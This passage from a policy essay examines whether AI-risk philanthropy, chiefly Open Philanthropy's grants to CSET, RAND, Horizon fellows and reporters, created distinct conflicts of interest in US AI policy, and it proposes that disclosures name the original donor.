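The critics disagree about what the government should do. Raji and Venkatasubramanian wanted Congress to deal with bias, privacy and misinformation. The Project On Government Oversight wanted stricter ethics rules for fellows, whoever paid them. Sacks wanted a light hand on the industry so that America could beat China. Some suspicion also comes from the left, where the liberal site Talking Points Memo published a post with the title *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*

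By late 2025, though, the most powerful critics were opponents of regulation. The White House called Utah's HB 286 "unfixable" and, according to a source cited in Axios' *White House pressures Utah lawmaker to kill AI transparency bill* (2026), offered no changes that would make the bill acceptable. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* sets out the argument that rigid safety plans could slow innovation and that differing state laws would leave companies uncertain. Those are reasonable objections to a policy, and their merit doesn't depend on whether anyone funded Encode.

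One of Cruz's later inquiries suggests that the policy mattered more to him than the donor. As chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, he questioned the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose AI work concerned privacy and discrimination, about grants from two federal agencies. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Investigates AI Nonprofit for Potential Misuse of Taxpayer Funds* accuses the forum of promoting heavy-handed state laws while posing as a neutral facilitator. He had said similar things about groups with AI-risk money. The targets of both inquiries had supported Biden's executive order on AI. Two inquiries are a small sample, but a senator who objected mainly to private money in policy would be unlikely to investigate a group over federal grants.

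The critics may still be right. Adelstein told Roytburg that a risk isn't less serious because some rich people believe in it. By the same logic, a conflict of interest can be real even when a venture capitalist points it out.

### The case that AI-risk money raised distinct conflicts

AI-risk funding was more concentrated than foreign-government funding at Brookings. A foreign ministry that pays Brookings competes with other donors and can at most end a programme if it dislikes a finding, whereas Open Philanthropy could have closed CSET by withdrawing its money. Open Philanthropy was also the main funder of the wider field, so a scholar who lost its support had few other funders to turn to.

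Moskovitz also owned part of a company that the research might help or harm, and his grant budget is still tied to Anthropic's fortunes. Bass argues that this creates a loop in which Anthropic's growth gives its shareholders' charities more to spend on warnings about AI and on evaluators, and the warnings increase demand for the evaluators.

Bass overstates parts of his case. He writes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", but METR takes no money from AI companies. He also says that Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio, which is possible, but no public filing yet confirms it. Still, people in the field share the underlying worry. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn are "pretty leveraged into AI", and asks colleagues what would happen to the field's funding if the leading companies lost 80 percent of their value.

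The people involved also know one another unusually well. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board and that two of Horizon's leaders had worked at CSET. People who have worked together for years and share many beliefs can coordinate without anyone giving orders.

Placed staff help a single donor's view reach an official by several routes. Suppose a senator thinks a licensing bill is as likely to be good as bad. A think-tank scholar, a fellow in her office, an outside evaluator and a newspaper article all favour it. If each is twice as likely to favour a good bill as a bad one, and each judged independently, the odds that the bill is good rise from even to 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If all four reflect one donor's judgement, the odds should rise only to 2 to 1, or 67 percent. The right figure would lie somewhere between, but unless the senator knows that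 the four share a donor, she can't correct for it and would be misled even if all four were honest.

### The case that ordinary scrutiny fell unevenly

The first defence is that Weiss-Blatt could map AI-risk money partly because Open Philanthropy had published its grants. Nobody can map as accurately what AI companies and venture capitalists give think tanks. Robin Davies made the same point about Norway in 2014. If donors are only punished for disclosing their grants, the next one will give through an intermediary.

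Each feature also has a precedent. Peter Lewis gave money for marijuana research, Carnegie and MacArthur funded work on Soviet weapons, some foundations hold their founders' shares, and scientific societies pay congressional fellows. Few people concluded from any of this that the donors had captured the government.

The AI-risk grants also had looser terms than Norway's agreement. No public document shows a grantee offering Open Philanthropy the "public validation" that Brookings offered Lennar. RAND even published a result that went against its donor's fears.

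The opponents also have interests. OpenAI demanded information from groups that wanted it regulated, and Sacks came from a venture capital firm. They have more money and power than any think tank. An official who hears only about Moskovitz's interests will discount his grantees' advice and take the industry's at face value, which leaves her worse informed than if nobody had mentioned anyone's interests.

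This defence is strongest against the campaign of 2025 and 2026. It is weaker against Politico's original reporting and the Project On Government Oversight, which had criticised industry-funded fellows years before Horizon existed. Anyone making it also has to explain why CSET escaped attention for so long despite a level of dependence that would have embarrassed Brookings.

### New in kind, or only in degree

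| Feature | Closest older case | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| One donor supplies most of the budget | Qatar and Brookings's Doha centre | Degree: a larger sum, and a whole institution |
| The donor has shares in a company that the research affects | Eric Schmidt, Google and New America | Degree: a smaller private interest since 2025, but a much faster-growing company |
| Donor and scholars share beliefs | The Charles Koch Foundation and university hiring | Degree: a smaller and closer group of people |
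| Outside money pays for staff in government | Scientific societies and Schmidt | Degree: one donor funded Horizon's entire first class |
| One donor pays for research, government staff, evaluators and journalists on the same issue | Schmidt, in part | Possibly kind |

Even the last row is arguable, because Schmidt also reached officials by more than one route. He gave to New America and CSET, and his philanthropy paid for staff in the White House. But he was never the main funder of a whole field, whereas Open Philanthropy was the largest donor to AI-risk work. It supported CSET, RAND, Horizon's fellows, Redwood Research's investigators and Tarbell's reporters. In the cases involving Norway, Qatar, Lennar and the arms makers, no single donor funded so many kinds of adviser.

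That combination needs a different remedy from the one that worked for Brookings. Even if each recipient publishes its donors and follows good internal rules, the senator in the example will still count one judgement four times. She would need to know that all four share a funder, so a fellow's disclosure form, a witness statement and a newspaper's note to readers should name the original donor as well as the organisation that passed on the money. The same rule would show her if Nvidia or a foreign ministry funded several of her advisers, so Congress could adopt it without deciding whether AI-risk donors are a special case.
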